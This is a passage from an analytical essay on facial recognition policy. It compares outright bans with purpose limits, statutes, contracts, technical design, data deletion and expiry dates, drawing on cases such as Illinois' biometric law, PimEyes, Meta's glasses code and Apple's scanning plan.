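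Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger raise a similar worry about technology that already exists. In *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*, they call facial recognition a Trojan horse, and they list finding missing people, which is the agency's purpose, among the benefits that tempt people to accept it.

In *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement From Using Facial Recognition Technology*, Selinger and Hartzog (2020) base their argument largely on how much of the system is already in place. They note that the FBI could search about 640 million photographs but held only 145 million fingerprint records. Police can photograph a crowd from a distance, but they have to touch people to take their fingerprints. They also think accurate software might be more dangerous than faulty software, because officials would want to use it more often.

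Selinger and Hartzog have little faith in rules short of a ban. In *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance* (2019), they argue that consent can't work because people cannot see the risks they would be agreeing to. Hartzog, in *Amazon Needs to Stop Providing Facial Recognition Tech for the Government*, adds that procedures and "boilerplate contracts" are too weak to overcome the incentives to exploit the technology. They oppose exceptions even for emergencies, because they expect exceptions to get people used to routine use. In terms of the model, A is already close to 1 once the police have the software, and N rises towards 1 regardless of the rules.

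But legislators can repeal a ban or, as in New Orleans, relax it. If N rises over time because people get used to the technology, a ban might not last any longer than a purpose limit. The best reason to think it would is that a ban is easier to enforce. Every search breaches a ban, whereas enforcing a purpose limit requires finding out why an officer ran the search. A ban also prevents detectives from accumulating solved cases that they can later cite as reasons to keep the system. San Francisco's ban has gaps but is still in force.

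In *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI* (2019), Luke Stark, then a researcher at Microsoft, makes the more radical argument that the technology is socially toxic simply because people build it, whatever they intend. He thinks that assigning numbers to faces so that a computer can compare and rank them is the same kind of operation that has long sustained ideas of race, and that perfect accuracy would not change this. He would ban the technology for almost all purposes, with a possible exception for tools that help blind people, under a regulator like the one that approves medical devices. He also expects light-hearted uses, such as cartoon masks that follow the user's expression, to get people used to the rest.

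If Stark is right, the model is irrelevant, because the missing-children system would do harm from the day it opened even if nobody ever misused it. His argument is stronger against software that sorts faces by race or mood than against software that only checks whether two photographs show the same child. He replies that comparing photographs depends on the same sorting, but a reader who doesn't already share his theory of race has little reason to agree.

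The comparison with plutonium also breaks down in practice. States can control plutonium because it is hard to make and easy to track, but face search is neither. In a talk at UVA Law, Kashmir Hill attributed Clearview's quick success to open-source code that anyone with some technical skill could use, and said its founder's earlier products included an app called Trump Hair. One agency's refusal to build face search therefore lowers A only a little.

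### Objections to a ban

A common objection is that a ban on face search leaves other forms of surveillance in place. The New York Times' *We're banning facial recognition. We're missing the point* (2020) argues that modern mass surveillance consists of identifying people, linking records about them, and treating them differently as a result, and that face recognition is only one way to identify them. Police who can't search faces can still ask for phone locations or number-plate records. If they switch to those, the ban reduces the chance that face search is misused by more than it reduces the chance that demonstrators are tracked.

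EFF opposes a ban on private use for a different reason. It argues that people have a right to build and use technology as well as a right to be free from it. It would instead require companies to get consent before taking anyone's faceprint and to collect no more than they need, and it would let people sue companies that violate their rights.

Hill points to a precedent that partly supports both sides. In the mid-20th century, Americans worried that tiny microphones and telephone taps would end private conversation. Congress and the states restricted secret recording, which is why most surveillance cameras in American streets still record pictures without sound. The equipment has been cheap for decades, so cost doesn't explain the lack of sound. The precedent shows that a society can hold back a capability that everyone could easily use, but the restrictions began before most companies and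 police forces depended on recording street conversations.

### Purpose limits and who can undo them

A purpose limit protects people only while it is in force. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the city repeals its limit, which would raise N from 0.3 back to 0.6. After ten years, there is about a 35% chance that the limit is still in force, the expected value of N is about 0.5, and open development is no safer than secrecy was in the table. The protection therefore depends on who can remove the limit and how hard it is to do so.

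| Type of limit | Mainly lowers | Who can undo it | What that takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | N | The legislature | A vote, or officials who ignore the law |
| Contract | N | The parties to it | An amendment, often a private one |
| Technical design | A | Whoever controls the software and records | An update or a new upload |
| Data deletion | A | Nobody, if no copies exist | Collecting the data again |
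| Expiry date | A | The legislature | A vote to renew |

Limits that lower A better address the critics' main worry because they don't depend on people continuing to object. Deleted photographs stay deleted even if people stop caring about face search, whereas a statute would lose its supporters.

#### Statutes and contracts

Legislators can weaken a statute without repealing it. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get consent before taking faceprints or fingerprints, and has let people sue for $1,000 or $5,000 per violation. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that every scan counts as a separate violation, and the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it could owe its workers $17 billion for scanning their fingerprints. The next year the legislature limited each person to one payment. Companies still need consent, but breaking the rule now costs them much less. The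 law has never covered government agencies, so it would not help a demonstrator in the invented city.

How easily a law can be loosened depends largely on who passed it. A city council can loosen its own ordinance at an evening meeting, while changing an EU regulation normally requires the agreement of both the European Parliament and the national governments. Singapore's law on contact-tracing data expressly overrode the older police power that had caused the trouble, which is a useful feature in a law at any level of government.

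Contracts are easier to change because the people they protect usually are not parties to them. If the agency's contract with its supplier forbids searches for demonstrators, the two can amend it without asking any demonstrator. Company pledges are weaker still, since a company can withdraw one on its own.

Terms of use can also be unenforceable in practice. PimEyes, a website that finds other pictures of a face, tells customers to search only for themselves. Hill found that subscribers can run 25 searches a day for about $30 a month, and that the software doesn't check whose face they search for. One man told her he had used the site to find the real names of women in pornography, and had then looked for naked pictures of his female friends.

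A court settlement is a stronger kind of contract because a judge can enforce it, but it often has an end date. Clearview's promise not to serve the Illinois police, for example, lasts five years.

#### Technical design

A phone that unlocks by face compares the face with a template stored on the phone, so the manufacturer has no central collection for the police to demand. The agency could similarly store the missing children's templates on devices in its shelters. Police looking for a demonstrator would then have no central system to search.

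This limits who holds the data, but it does not limit whom the device can scan. Meta's smart glasses are an example. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had included face recognition code since January in a phone app that was on 50 million phones, although it said publicly that it had made no final decision about the feature. The code turned faces seen through the glasses into biometric signatures and stored the unrecognized ones locally.

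Meta removed the code a day after WIRED reported it in June, and denied that the report was the reason. Quintin and Alajaji (2026), in *VICTORY*, credit the public outcry for the removal. Meta could restore the code with another software update. However, outsiders could find this code because it was on people's phones, and they could not have inspected a system running only on Meta's servers.

In August 2021, Apple tried to limit a planned child-protection system to its stated purpose. The software would have compared photographs being uploaded to iCloud with a list of known images of child abuse. To prevent any one government from adding other pictures, Apple planned to use only images that child-safety organizations in at least two countries had listed. Critics said governments could order Apple to change the list or the rule. Apple postponed the plan within a month and abandoned it in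 December 2022.

Apple's purpose was as benign as the missing-children agency's, and Apple had announced its design in detail. People still objected, mostly to later uses that nobody had proposed. This is hard to reconcile with the premise that people who accept a capability for a good purpose will also accept its later uses. The detailed announcement also let experts criticize specific parts of the design.

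The agency could borrow Apple's idea and require two keys to add a photograph, one held by the agency and the other by an independent privacy commissioner. If each would wrongly agree to a police request 20% of the time, and they decided independently, both would wrongly agree only 4% of the time. A council vote ordering both to cooperate would make the second key useless, so the design works best with a law that the council can't easily change.

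#### Deletion and expiry dates

Deletion is the hardest limit to reverse, but officials have to carry it out. After a 2012 law, police in England and Wales destroyed the DNA profiles of about 1.7 million people who had not been convicted of a crime. The High Court also ruled in 2012 that the Metropolitan Police were unlawfully keeping photographs of people who had never been convicted, but in 2017 the Home Office left it to such people to apply for deletion. Many of those photographs stayed in the collections that British police now search with facial recognition.

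The agency could delete each child's photograph when the child comes home, and each picture taken in a shelter as soon as the search is over. That would keep the collection small, so a police chief who obtained it would get little from it. The city would need a separate rule for the police's own photographs.

If a system has an expiry date, its supporters need a majority to keep it, instead of its opponents needing one to end it. Supporters often succeed. For example, Congress gave the power behind the NSA's collection of phone records an expiry date in 2001, then renewed it repeatedly until 2020.

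An expiry date on a ban, unlike one on a permission, lets the practice resume if legislators do nothing. Selinger and Hartzog listed California among three states that had stopped police from using face recognition with body cameras. California's ban was limited to three years, and it lapsed at the start of 2023 because legislators did not extend it. A cautious council should put an expiry date on permission to use face search, not on a ban.
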